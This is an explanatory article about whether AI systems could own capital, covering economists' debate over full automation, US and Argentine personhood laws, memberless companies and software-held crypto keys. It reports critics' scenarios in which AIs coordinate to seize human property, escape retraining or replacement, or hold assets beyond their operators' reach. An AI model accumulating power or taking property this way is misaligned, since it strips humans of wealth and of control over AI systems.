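# Property rights over capital when AI systems own private assets

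## What owning capital means, and how the dispute began

Property rights over capital are the recognised claims under which people, companies and states hold land, buildings, machines and shares. Until now, every owner has been a human or an organisation run by humans. AI systems that buy and hold assets for themselves would be a new kind of owner, and economists and AI researchers disagree about what would happen to human owners alongside them. The disagreement took its present form in the last days of 2025, when the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast interviewer Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They predicted that under full automation the richest owners and their heirs would end up with nearly everything, unless governments taxed capital heavily and worldwide. Several of their critics were more concerned about whether humans would own capital at all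 than about which humans would own it.

### Title and control

A property right is a claim, which others recognise, to use a thing, take its income, exclude people from it and transfer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) breaks ordinary title to a physical object into a liberty to use it, a right to exclusive possession (everybody else has a duty to keep off), a power to let others in, and a power to transfer the whole title to someone else. Many theorists call ownership a bundle of rights because these parts can be held separately. A tenant, for example, can use a flat but cannot sell it. Other theorists prefer to think of ownership as one substantial relation between a person and a thing. Whichever view is right, the bundle is more useful here because a human owner might well keep some of the parts and lose others.

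The word "property" also has a narrow and a wide sense. The narrow sense covers only things that someone can physically possess, which excludes company shares. The wide sense covers every right that can pass to another holder, including anything that creditors could claim in a bankruptcy. The wide sense is the one that matters for AI, because a person with a stake in a chip factory almost always owns shares rather than the machines.

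An ownership claim works only if somebody backs it. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman owns a steel factory and wants to close it, but her employees occupy the plant to keep it running. She can call the police instead of fighting the employees or paying someone to remove them. The economist Armen Alchian, whose definition appears in Econlib's *Property Rights*, named government-administered force and social ostracism as the two kinds of backing.

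Title is legal ownership, while control is the practical power to decide how an asset is used. *Economic Property Rights*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, defines a legal right as authority under the law to make a choice about something, and an economic right as the ability, "in expected terms", to actually make that choice. Legal rights usually strengthen economic ones, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for them. A thief controls a stolen car without any title to it. A squatter's hold on land is weak because the squatter expects less help from police and courts, not simply because the deed is missing.

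The phrase about expectation means that a right comes in degrees. If a machine earns $100 a year and its legal owner has a 60% chance of collecting the money, the economic right is worth about $60 a year. If the courts stop enforcing the title and the owner has no other way to defend it, that figure can fall towards zero even though the legal title hasn't changed.

### Capital, and what full automation changes

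Capital is everything productive besides labour. Trammell and Patel give the chair and scissors in a barber's shop as examples. Chips, robots, buildings and land are also capital, as are the shares that give ownership of them. The capital share is the part of a country's income that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers. In developed countries it has ranged between 20 and 40 percent for as long as it has been measured, though one recent measure for American business outside farming reached 44 percent.

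This stability is surprising given how much machinery people have built since the Industrial Revolution. The standard explanation is that capital and labour are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is plentiful. Suppose ten workers have one hammer each, and each worker with a hammer produces $100 of goods a day. An eleventh hammer adds almost nothing because no one is free to use it. As owners buy more hammers, the return on each hammer falls and the wages workers can demand rise. The inequality caused by saving among the rich therefore corrects itself.

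Now suppose the owners can buy robots that swing a hammer as well as a person does. Each robot is a substitute for a worker, and the hundredth robot adds as much output as the first. Ten workers and 90 robots produce $10,000 a day, of which the workers earn at most $1,000, or 10 percent. With 990 robots, their share is at most 1 percent. Wages haven't fallen in this example, but they have become very small compared with the income of whoever owns the robots.

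Trammell and Patel call this condition full automation. In a January 2026 note, they explained that the term means machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. People might still work, and wages might even be very high.

There is strong evidence that the hammer case describes the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. No such record can exist yet for the robot case. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell pointed out that in one sense nobody has fully automated anything yet. If one counts the labour that went into the machines, back through the supply chain, capital earns only about half the value of American computers and electronics, and that share has been very stable.

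Whether the capital share would approach 100 percent also depends on what people want to buy. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, argued in the same interview that people will pay for human involvement, such as a doctor who delivers the diagnosis in person after software has done everything else. He described an experiment in which participants bid real money for an art print and valued a unique print much more highly when a person had made it than when an AI had. When the experimenters said that 500 copies existed, the price of the human-made print dropped a lot, while the price of the AI print did not change. If such tastes are strong and widespread, and people tire of machine-made goods quickly enough, wages could remain a large share of income.

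Trammell answered that the range of machine-made goods keeps growing. A Mongolian of the distant past might have expected very wealthy people to get their fill of horses, yurts and yogurt and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects this pattern to continue but granted that "it could go either way", which seems a fair statement of the evidence. The prediction that nearly all income would go to owners of capital depends as much on what people will want to buy as on what machines can do. What follows takes that prediction as a premise.

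### The essay and the replies

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn better returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, for the reason the hammers illustrate, but probably right about a future in which robots have removed that correction.

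Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everybody has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, by their estimate, well above 0.9 for holdings of public stock. If everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return after full automation, they argue, income inequality would settle at a high level, such as 0.95. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. But the rich would probably save more and invest better, partly because many of the fastest-growing firms are private and closed to small investors, in which case inequality would not settle at all. They propose a steeply progressive tax on capital that every country applies, which they call "essentially the only way" to stop this process. In his note introducing their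 essay, Patel imagined the descendants of today's most patient AI investors "controlling all the galaxies".

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* had already discussed a milder form of the worry. Another blogger had argued that AI would take over all work, including founding companies, while everyone had equally good AI investment advice. All fortunes would then grow at the same rate, and the existing ranking of wealth would stay the same. In Trammell and Patel's version, the gaps between fortunes widen.

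Some economists met the essay on its own ground. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, took up two of its claims, that labour's share goes to zero and that only a global capital tax would then help. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as Zvi, went for the premises instead. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, written the same week, agreed that the conclusion follows ("This is basic math") once one adds several assumptions that Trammell and Patel had left implicit:

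- The world goes on supporting human beings, and they thrive in it.
- Humans remain the main holders of capital, which means that AIs hold little.
- Humans control their own decisions and invest sensibly, although the machines around them think far better than they do.
- Everyone honours private property claims indefinitely and at any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies.
- A human government exists that can impose taxes on capital and actually collect them.

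Zvi has the most trouble with the second assumption. In his view, if the law forbids AIs to own anything, they will find it hard to trade and operate, and the property system may stop working. If the law allows AIs to own property, they will be the best investors and will end up with the capital, even if they respect all human property rights. If humans don't lose their wealth fast enough that way, he expects the AIs to coordinate at some point and take what humans still own, while continuing to respect one another's property.

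Eliezer Yudkowsky, another critic, who has long warned about superintelligence, asked why anyone would treat human property law as a law of physics, and compared relying on it to waving a crayoned "I OWN YOU" card at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that property has not historically survived changes this large. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, mocked the wishful thinking of people who first believe that their labour will always be valuable and then, after giving that up, believe that their shares in AI companies will be. In a longer comment under the essay, Kulveit predicted that the human share of capital would go to "roughly 0", and that human influence over the state would shrink at about the same time, as governments came to rely less on human officials and soldiers.

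Apart from Kulveit's comment, these are assertions more than arguments, but they identify a real gap in the essay's argument. Trammell and Patel had presented the essay as exploring what follows if one accepts Piketty's model and believes that AI will bring about the world it describes. They discussed at some length whether democracy could survive. Their conclusion also depends on AIs respecting human property titles, but they did not argue that AIs would do so. By June 2026 Patel was asking a version of the critics' question, namely whether a few agents, human or AI, that value accumulation for its own sake would be enough to dominate the economy.

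Guive Assadi, by contrast, proposed giving AIs property rights as a way to protect humans. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Filan (2026), he argued that an AI with its own property would be reluctant to undermine the security of property in general. In the discussion under *On Owning Galaxies*, a later post on the same dispute, the blogger Scott Alexander defended the survival of property as one possible scenario among many. He argued that if companies succeed in making AIs that follow their published instructions, obey the law and serve their users, the economy after superintelligence could grow out of the present one, and money could keep its value. If they fail, he wrote, "obviously nobody gets anything".

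### Four ways for a claim to lose its meaning

People in this dispute often say that human property would "survive" or "vanish", but they do not always mean the same thing by these words. Suppose a woman owns $1 million in shares in an economy with a total wealth of $100 million, so she holds 1 percent.

Dilution happens if her shares double in value while other owners' holdings grow so quickly that total wealth reaches $10 billion. Nobody has taken anything from her and she is twice as rich, but she now holds only 0.02 percent of that total. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) cites a precedent from the Industrial Revolution, when industrialists who started with much less wealth overtook the landowning class. People disagree about how bad this is. Zvi would gladly accept a thousandfold gain while others own galaxies, provided the political order is stable,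 but concedes that this is a big condition because great wealth tends to turn into power.

She can also lose control while keeping legal title. The share register still shows her 1 percent, but AI managers decide what the machines do and whether to pay a dividend, and she cannot follow their reasoning well enough to object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder case, in which someone owns a historic building. If public agencies make enough of the decisions about it, the owner is really a steward of choices society has made.

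Expropriation means taking her shares without consent or fair payment. Yudkowsky's image of the sea brings this event to mind, and it is the only one of the four that requires somebody to break or rewrite the rules of ownership.

Taxation takes part of her holding under a general rule, and the government still recognises her ownership of the rest. Zvi calls aggressive wealth taxes the "nice" case of not respecting private property, whereas Trammell and Patel want such a tax partly to keep ownership widely spread. Patel has since raised the worry that a low rate would rise over time, as income tax rates did.

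An owner might well avoid one of these losses and suffer another, so evidence about expropriation, for example, does not settle much about dilution. Three questions arise for human owners of capital as a group: how much of it they would still own once AI systems can own it too; who, if anyone, would honour their remaining claims; and whether heavy wealth taxes would undermine those claims or help preserve them.

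## How an AI system can come to hold property

Zvi expects AIs to end up with most capital if the law lets them own it, which it currently does not. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) reviews the history of legal personality and concludes that AI systems "remain tools and property". If a trading program makes $1 million, the money belongs to the person or company that runs the program.

An AI system can hold title to property only if the law recognises it as a person. Nearly every legal system recognises human beings as persons, along with bodies such as companies, religious organisations and governments. Some countries also recognise other entities, and Chesterman mentions temples in India and a river in New Zealand. He thinks most states could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and, for now, none should.

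### Why companies can own things and AIs cannot

Legal personality gave medieval guilds and religious institutions continuity, and it later helped 17th-century joint-stock companies limit risk. Suppose ten merchants own a ship together. Each time one of them dies, a tenth of the ship passes to heirs, and a creditor may have to sue all ten owners. If a company owns the ship instead, the owner stays the same when a merchant dies, a creditor can sue the company alone, and each merchant risks only the money they put in.

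Theorists disagree about what makes a company a legal person, and their views have different implications for AI. On the aggregate view, a company is shorthand for a group of people who have agreed to act as one. This view doesn't extend to an AI, which isn't a group of people. On the concession view, a company exists because a state chose to create it. The US Supreme Court adopted this view in 1819 when it described a corporation as an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". A state could create an artificial being for an AI just as easily. Realists hold that companies develop interests and identities of their own. An AI might one day qualify on similar grounds, but Chesterman finds no evidence of consciousness in any current system and therefore rejects claims based on moral worth.

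The practical reasons for legal personhood apply only partly to AI systems. Continuity applies, since software can run for as long as somebody pays for the servers. Personhood would do little to make trade easier, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and similar laws already validate contracts that software concludes on a person's behalf. The main dispute is about accountability. Chesterman worries that if a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, even though the car has no assets.

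Argentina's government has proposed a legal form for companies run by AI. In an official statement, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), President Javier Milei argued that personhood lets an organisation have a net worth, which gives creditors something to claim and courts something to seize. By this argument, the case for personhood is stronger if AI-run firms are riskier than ordinary ones.

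Whether Milei or Chesterman is right depends on how much money the new legal person has. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has studied this problem (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). Creating an AI entity costs almost nothing, so an owner can divide one business among many entities with very little capital each. If an owner has 100 AI agents, each with a 1 percent chance per year of causing $1 million of harm, the expected harm is $1 million a year. If one company with $5 million runs them all, victims will usually collect in full. If the owner instead splits them among 100 companies with $10,000 each, no victim collects more than $10,000, and the owner's expected cost falls from $1 million to $10,000 a year.

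Zucca is also concerned that many entities run on the same underlying model. One defect could make all 100 agents fail together, causing $100 million of harm when their combined assets are only $1 million. Insurance that pools independent risks doesn't work well in that situation. Zucca concludes that the model developer's incentive matters most, and that under current liability rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm.

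This also weakens another of Milei's arguments. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody can send an AI to prison, but also suggested that bankruptcy would be like death for one. Milei replied that an AI facing death should be more careful than an executive facing prison. But bankruptcy isn't much like death if the same model is running in 99 other companies and a replacement company costs almost nothing to create.

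A legislature could also give AIs the power to own property without treating them like humans in other ways. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) distinguishes the orthodox theory, on which a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties, from the bundle theory, on which personhood is a cluster of separate rights and liabilities. Proposals to give AIs private law rights (to own property, make contracts and sue) would grant them only a few of the rights in that cluster.

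### Statutes against AI ownership

Several American states have instead passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Idaho was first, in 2022, after the bill's sponsor warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". The section preserves the status of companies and other entities that Idaho law recognised before July 2022.

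Utah followed with Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), under which a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" artificial intelligence, among other things. Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood to cover the rights of non-human persons such as companies as well as those of individuals, so a court could not get around the ban by treating an AI as a kind of corporation. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged the law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025).

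Tennessee enacted its own version in 2026. According to the official caption, reproduced in FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, the law "clarifies" that the word "person" in the state's code excludes AI and also "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine". The vote in one chamber was 93 to 2. The law firm Orrick gives 23 April 2026 as the law's effective date and lists "human being", "life" and "natural person" as further terms that exclude AI, though the caption names only "person".

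A definition is weaker than a ban, as Liebman points out about North Dakota, where legislators removed the prohibition from a similar bill and kept only a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's laws. Tennessee's caption also describes a definition. In practice the difference may be small, because a later legislature can repeal either one.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would treat AI systems as incapable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property", including land, intellectual property, financial accounts and digital assets. Anything an AI generates or manages would go to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". The bill contains no rule for choosing among these parties when different companies develop, deploy and operate a model.

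Ohio's House Bill 469 would also void the appointment of an AI as a company's officer, director or manager. In some cases it would let courts hold a subsidiary's parent company liable, for example when somebody deliberately gave the subsidiary too little capital to pay damages. The sponsor told News From The States that courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". In April 2026 the bill was in committee and the full House had not voted on it, according to the Ohio House's record, *House Bill 469*.

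Missouri and Oklahoma have considered similar measures. The Missouri bill, summarised in the Missouri House's *HB 1746*, would also declare AI systems non-sentient and deny them any form of legal personhood. The Oklahoma House passed a similar bill on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2, according to LexBlog. That bill does not seem to have become law, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI regulation.

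These measures all concern the AI's own legal status. They have much less effect when a legal person holds the title and an AI makes the decisions.

### Companies and trusts that follow an AI's decisions

The simplest arrangement is an ordinary company whose human directors do whatever an AI recommends. The company has title to the assets, and the shareholders own the company. The AI has control for as long as the directors keep following its recommendations. Ohio's ban on AI directors would not stop this, since a human director could sign every recommendation without reading it.

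A creditor is in a fairly normal position here, because the company has a name, an address and a bank account, and a court can seize its assets or wind it up. Directors also owe the company a duty of care, so having followed the AI's instructions may be a poor defence.

The AI's control is real but insecure, because shareholders can replace the directors and directors can replace the software. If there is an 80 percent chance each year that they leave a particular AI in charge, the chance that it is still in charge after ten years is about 11 percent. The chance could be much higher if the AI ran the business so well that interfering looked foolish. Shareholders would then lose control while keeping their title, as the previous section described.

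In a trust, a trustee holds legal title to property and must use it for the benefit of someone else, the beneficiary. The person who sets up the trust can direct the trustee to follow an AI's investment decisions, but the beneficiaries can sue if the trustee neglects their interests, and a court can appoint a new trustee.

An AI cannot normally be the beneficiary of a private trust, because the beneficiary must be able to enforce the trust in court. But many US states allow trusts for a purpose, such as looking after a pet, with a human appointed to see that the trustee complies. Somebody could try to set up a trust whose purpose was to keep a certain model running. The AI would own nothing, but the trustee would have to spend the trust's money on it. A judge might refuse to accept this as a valid purpose, and some states limit how long such trusts can last.

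### A company with no human members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued since 2014 that US law already permits something closer to ownership by software. The argument uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a form of business whose owners (called members) can write most of their own rules in an operating agreement. It goes as follows:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and is its only member.
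2. The founder writes an operating agreement under which the company must act on the decisions of a particular piece of software.
3. The founder transfers money or other assets to the company.
4. The founder resigns, leaving the company with no members.

If the company survives the last step, it holds title to its assets, the software controls them, and no human owner can change the agreement. The software is still not a legal person, but it can act through the company, which is a legal person.

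The most direct objection to that last step is that, under the model statute many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule, which the operating agreement can override. A judge might well answer that legislators wrote the rule for companies that lose their last member by accident, and never meant to allow companies to operate permanently without members. In a variant of the scheme, two LLCs own each other so that each always has a member, but a court could look past this arrangement and conclude that no person owns either company.

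An LLC with no human members also faces practical difficulties. It has to keep a registered agent, file reports and pay fees. Banks ask which people ultimately own or control a business before they open an account. If filings lapse, the state can dissolve the company. A creditor can still sue it and collect from any assets within the court's reach, but no human member will be there to negotiate or explain where the money went.

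The statutes against AI personhood fit awkwardly with this scheme. The legal scholar Linda Halsey, whose article Liebman cites, wants Idaho to lift its ban. Halsey thinks the ban conflicts with the corporate status of companies run by AI, or "autonomous corporations". The legal person in that case is the company, and Idaho has long recognised companies as legal persons.

Argentina's government has proposed to permit explicitly what Bayern finds implicit in existing law. In May 2026 it sent Congress a bill that would replace the 1972 general companies law and create a "non-human corporation". AI agents or robots could run such an entity, which could sign contracts and hold assets and would not need human shareholders, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). Even its most autonomous form would need a human legal representative to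 sign whatever requires a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. It would also need a human compliance officer where anti-money-laundering rules apply.

Reactions in Argentina have varied widely. In ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), experts consulted by the news agency EFE called the bill a leap into the void. The minister Federico Sturzenegger told a Senate committee in June that there was no reason to expect such companies to be less safe (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the national company registry, thought the press had overstated what the bill contained, and said in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that AI was not yet a subject of law in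 Argentina. The human requirements in the draft support his reading. In late September, EFE was still describing the measure as a bill.

If the bill passes, it may have effects outside Argentina. Chesterman expects that if one state gave AI systems some kind of personality, others would probably recognise it. Utah's statute forbids recognising personhood "in" an AI, but an Argentine company run by an AI is arguably not itself an AI. A Utah court would have to decide whether the statute applies to such a company.

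### A wallet whose key only the software holds

Cryptocurrency is a way to hold value without a company or a bank. Whoever has a wallet's private key, a secret number, can sign payments from it, and the network accepts any valid signature, whether a person or a program produced it. Normally a human has the key or can get it. But a developer can run an AI agent inside a sealed section of a processor that generates the key and never releases it, so even the machine's operator cannot read it.

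The agent then has nearly complete control over the coins, but it is unclear who holds title to them. Software cannot hold title. The most likely owner is the person who deployed the agent, or those who funded it, depending on what they agreed. Ohio's bill would partly settle the question by giving the assets to the person responsible for the AI.

Winning a judgment would be easier than collecting on it. Suppose the agent causes a loss of $200,000 and has $300,000 in its wallet. A court finds the developer liable and orders payment from the wallet, and the developer truthfully replies that nobody can extract the key. The court could order the hosting company to shut down the server, but this might destroy the only copy of the key and make the coins inaccessible to everyone. It could do better by ordering exchanges to refuse the coins. Issuers of some dollar-backed tokens can also freeze tokens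 held at a given address. The creditor would probably end up pursuing the developer's own house and savings.

People who run such a project together without forming a company may be exposed in the same way. A federal court in California found that a DAO, an organisation that runs on blockchain rules, could count as a general partnership, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. General partners have no limited liability, so each can owe the partnership's whole debt.

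### What AI agents hold today

AI agents already spend money, but headlines often overstate what they own. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account from the payments company Ant International that agents can use to move money under set permissions. Because it is a business account, the money belongs to the business. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues against assuming that agents need their own money to spend on a company's behalf. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that existing US law cannot hold the agents responsible when something goes wrong.

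Under the Roman law of *peculium*, a master could let a slave manage a fund and trade with it, although the slave could own nothing and the fund remained the master's. Chesterman notes that some scholars have proposed it as a model for AI, but considers a long-discarded law of slavery a weak basis for the argument. Still, it describes an agent with a spending limit quite accurately.

The sums in the well-known cases are small, and humans kept control of the money. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let one of its models run a small office shop with a starting balance of about $1,000, but the model never owned the money. The closest case to an AI with a fortune is Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Later that year, admirers sent its wallet a joke cryptocurrency that its posts had made popular, and the holding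 was soon worth more than $1 million on paper. News stories called the chatbot a millionaire, but Ayrey controlled the wallet. The paper value also depended on publicity, and a large sale would have pushed down the token's price.

Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a humanoid robot called Sophia in 2017, and Tokyo gave online "residency" to a chatbot representing a seven-year-old boy. Chesterman calls these stunts, and neither gave a machine any property.

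### What substantial private assets would require

An owner of capital keeps whatever is left after expenses and can reinvest it. When one of today's AI agents makes a profit, the money goes to the business that deployed it, so an agent with a spending limit is not an owner in this sense. A larger limit would not change that, which makes the number of agents with accounts a poor measure of how much capital is passing out of human ownership.

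The AI would also need some protection from its own owner. A company that owns a model can retrain, delete or replace it, and so indirectly controls anything the model controls. A memberless LLC that rented its model from an AI developer would have the same weakness, because the developer could end the contract. The LLC would be safer if it owned its machines and used them to run a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download.

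It is also unclear who the owner would be. The same model can run as thousands of copies at once, and its developer may replace it within months, so a fund that belongs to "the AI" could belong to one copy, to all of them, or to the next version. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) describes the "swarm-like nature" of current systems as a growing problem for any claim that they are persons. A company avoids this uncertainty about ownership because its identity is an entry in a register, which stays the same whichever model makes the decisions.

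Owning the most valuable assets also requires legal recognition. A private key is enough to control bitcoin, but not to own a chip factory or farmland. Land and company shares must be registered in the name of a legal person, and a buyer will not pay full price for a building if the courts may not uphold the sale. An AI could therefore accumulate tokens without anyone's permission, but to hold land, machines and shares on a large scale it would need either a change in the law or a company to hold them for it.

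## How ownership could pass from humans to AIs without theft

Suppose a legislature lets AIs own property, or AIs hold assets through companies that reliably follow their decisions. Even if courts enforce every title and nobody takes anyone else's property, humans could end up with a small share of the world's capital because AI holdings grow faster than theirs.

### The arithmetic of shares

Let gA be the yearly growth rate of everything AIs own, after whatever they spend, and let gH be the same rate for humans. If the two sides start with wealth A and H, the ratio of AI wealth to human wealth after t years is

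(A/H) × exp((gA − gH)t)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the gap between the two rates matters. If the gap is zero, shares stay where they are however fast the economy grows. This is the case that Astral Codex Ten discussed, in which equally good investment advice gives everyone the same return.

Suppose AIs start with 1 percent of all wealth and humans with 99 percent, and both earn 20 percent a year. AIs reinvest all their returns, while humans spend a quarter of theirs, so AI wealth grows at 20 percent a year and human wealth at 15 percent. The ratio of AI to human wealth therefore grows by 5 percent a year, and the two sides are level after about 92 years. The change is easy to miss for a long time, since AIs hold only about 11 percent of all wealth after 50 years. After 184 years, AIs hold 99 percent and humans hold 1 percent.

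Humans get enormously richer in the meantime. When the two sides draw level, human wealth has grown about 970,000-fold, on top of everything humans have spent along the way. Other combinations of returns and spending give these results:

| Return for both sides | Part of their return that humans spend | Years until AIs hold half | Growth of human wealth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | a quarter | 92 | 970,000-fold |
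| 20% | half | 46 | 99-fold |
| 100% | a quarter | 18 | 970,000-fold |
| 100% | half | 9 | 99-fold |

The rate of return affects when parity comes but not how rich humans are at that point. If humans spend a fraction s of their returns, their wealth will have grown by a factor of 99^((1 − s)/s) when parity arrives. The exponent is 3 if they spend a quarter of their returns and 1 if they spend half. Explosive economic growth would therefore bring parity within a decade or two, but humans would be just as rich at parity as if it had taken a century.

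The result is not very sensitive to the starting point either. If AIs began with a hundredth as much, 0.01 percent of all wealth, parity in the first case would take 184 years instead of 92. (These figures assume that returns compound continuously. If they arrive once a year, 92 years becomes 108.)

How much a human owner should mind depends on what she wants to buy. If she wants medicine, travel or anything else that machines can make in growing quantities, her absolute wealth matters, and she has gained a great deal. Land is different because its supply is fixed. If the price of an acre rises in line with total wealth, all human wealth at parity would buy about half as many acres as it did at the start. After 184 years it would buy about a hundredth as many, even though it had grown nearly a trillionfold by any other measure. A family that already owns its acre can stay there, as long as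 no tax or running cost rises with the land's value.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, described much the same sequence in an interview with Wiblin. He predicts a long, comfortable period in which goods and services get cheaper while the machine economy keeps doubling. He expects the frightening phase to come later, when land, energy or some other basic resource becomes scarce again and people have to compete with machines for it. He thinks others may by then see it as "criminally decadent" for a few dozen people to occupy an acre that could support millions of simulated minds.

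### Why AI holdings might grow faster

Trammell and Patel were writing about divergence among humans, but their reasoning also applies to AIs. They say the people who will "inherit the earth" after full automation are those who start out richest, save the most, take close to the ideal amount of risk, and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. Large investors may also earn better returns. Zvi objects that AIs would be the best investors if the law let them own property. In effect, he is saying that AIs would lead on nearly all of these advantages, though clearly not on initial wealth, which humans have and AIs do not.

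Saving is the most important way this could happen. Once almost all income comes from investments, anyone who persistently saves more than other people becomes increasingly wealthy relative to them, whatever the reason for saving. Astral Codex Ten gives an extreme example in which everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 a year and investments grow about 1,000-fold a year. A person who invests half of the first payment has $25 million when the second year begins, while friends who saved nothing have only their next $50,000.

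Humans need food and homes, and most also want to spend money on enjoyment. An AI needs chips and electricity, but if it buys more chips to run more profitable copies of itself, that spending counts as investment. Not every AI would save everything it earns, however. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, imagines an AI that works and invests in order to buy as many paperclips as possible. The money it spends on paperclips stops compounding, just as money a human spends on a holiday does.

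In his June 2026 interview, Patel argued that selection favors firms and agents that save more. They grow faster, so in time they account for most of the economy, even if they were rare at first. A variation on the first example supports him. Suppose only a tenth of the AI wealth belongs to AIs that reinvest everything, and the other AIs spend as freely as humans do. The savers then start with 0.1 percent of all wealth and reach half of it after 138 years.

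The economist Alex Imas doubted that many agents are like this. He said people usually accumulate wealth to win admiration and eventually spend it, as the industrialists who built libraries did. Patel replied that those industrialists gave their money away because they were going to die. Trammell added that some people do have an almost unlimited appetite for wealth, but that they haven't taken over because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Imas conceded that he had no answer if a few exceptions were enough.

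An AI need not grow old or leave its fortune to careless heirs, so this limit on accumulation may be weaker for AIs. Imas had a better argument, based on returns. If most owners have all the capital they want, the return on capital falls and they have less reason to keep reinvesting. At a return of 2 percent, with humans still spending a quarter of that return, parity would take more than 900 years.

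Better returns would have the same effect as more saving. Trammell and Patel point to American university endowments, the largest of which earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. They also point to the share of US corporate capital in private firms, which rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of technology whose value outsiders find hard to judge. Large investors have an advantage in such firms because they can pay to investigate what small investors have to guess.

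Suppose private firms make up a fifth of the market and return 30 percent a year, while public firms return 20 percent. An AI that can invest in both earns 22 percent, and a human with an ordinary index fund earns 20 percent. If the human also spends 5 percent of her wealth each year, the AI's wealth matches hers after 66 years, instead of the 92 it would take if both earned the same return. Trammell thinks this problem is modest. He told Patel that well under 20 percent of the value of sizeable American companies is private, and that AI may well make it cheaper for firms to go public.

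It is also unclear why this gap would favour AIs. The advantage comes from size, and at the start the large investors are human. Trammell and Patel also expect investors with the same budget to be able to buy equally good AI advice. If so, an AI investing for itself would do better than one investing for a human only if the human interfered, for example by hesitating over approvals or overruling good advice.

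New companies seem a more likely source of AI fortunes. Founders and early employees own much of a young firm while it grows fastest, which is how people without inherited money now become very rich. Trammell and Patel expect this to end once the entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital" whose human owners collect the gains. But if the entrepreneurs are AIs that can own shares, they can become rich in the same way.

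How much risk investors take also affects how fast their wealth grows. The Kelly rule gives the share of wealth to stake on a favourable bet to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, and so the long-run growth rate. Suppose a bet has a 60 percent chance of paying a profit equal to the stake and otherwise loses the stake. At these odds the rule is to stake 2p − 1 of one's wealth, where p is the chance of winning, so the stake is 20 percent. After 100 rounds, a typical investor who follows the rule has about 7.5 times the original sum, while one who stakes 5 percent each time has 2.4 times and one who stakes 40 percent has slightly less than the original sum. Staking everything each time gives the highest average result, but the chance of having any money left after ten rounds is 0.6 percent.

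Trammell and Patel state that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, and at least some people invest in roughly this way, the probability that those people own at least 99 percent of the world, or any other fraction short of all of it, approaches 1 over time. They do not claim that everyone ought to invest this way. A person with one house and two children has good reasons to be more cautious than the rule, which an AI may not have. But she could tell an AI adviser to follow the rule for her, so AIs would get ahead because they are willing to take more risk, not because they have a skill that humans can't hire.

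In the first example, if humans spent 99 percent of their wealth in a single spree, AIs would own as much as humans that year. A family that loses its fortune today can earn another, but after full automation wages would be too low to rebuild from. Trammell and Patel therefore expect the rich to commit more money to trusts that stop their descendants from spending it quickly. American foundations generally have to spend 5 percent of their assets a year, which would hardly slow their growth if interest rates were many times higher.

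AIs may find it much easier than humans to commit to a policy, as Trammell and Patel note, provided nobody can retrain or replace them.

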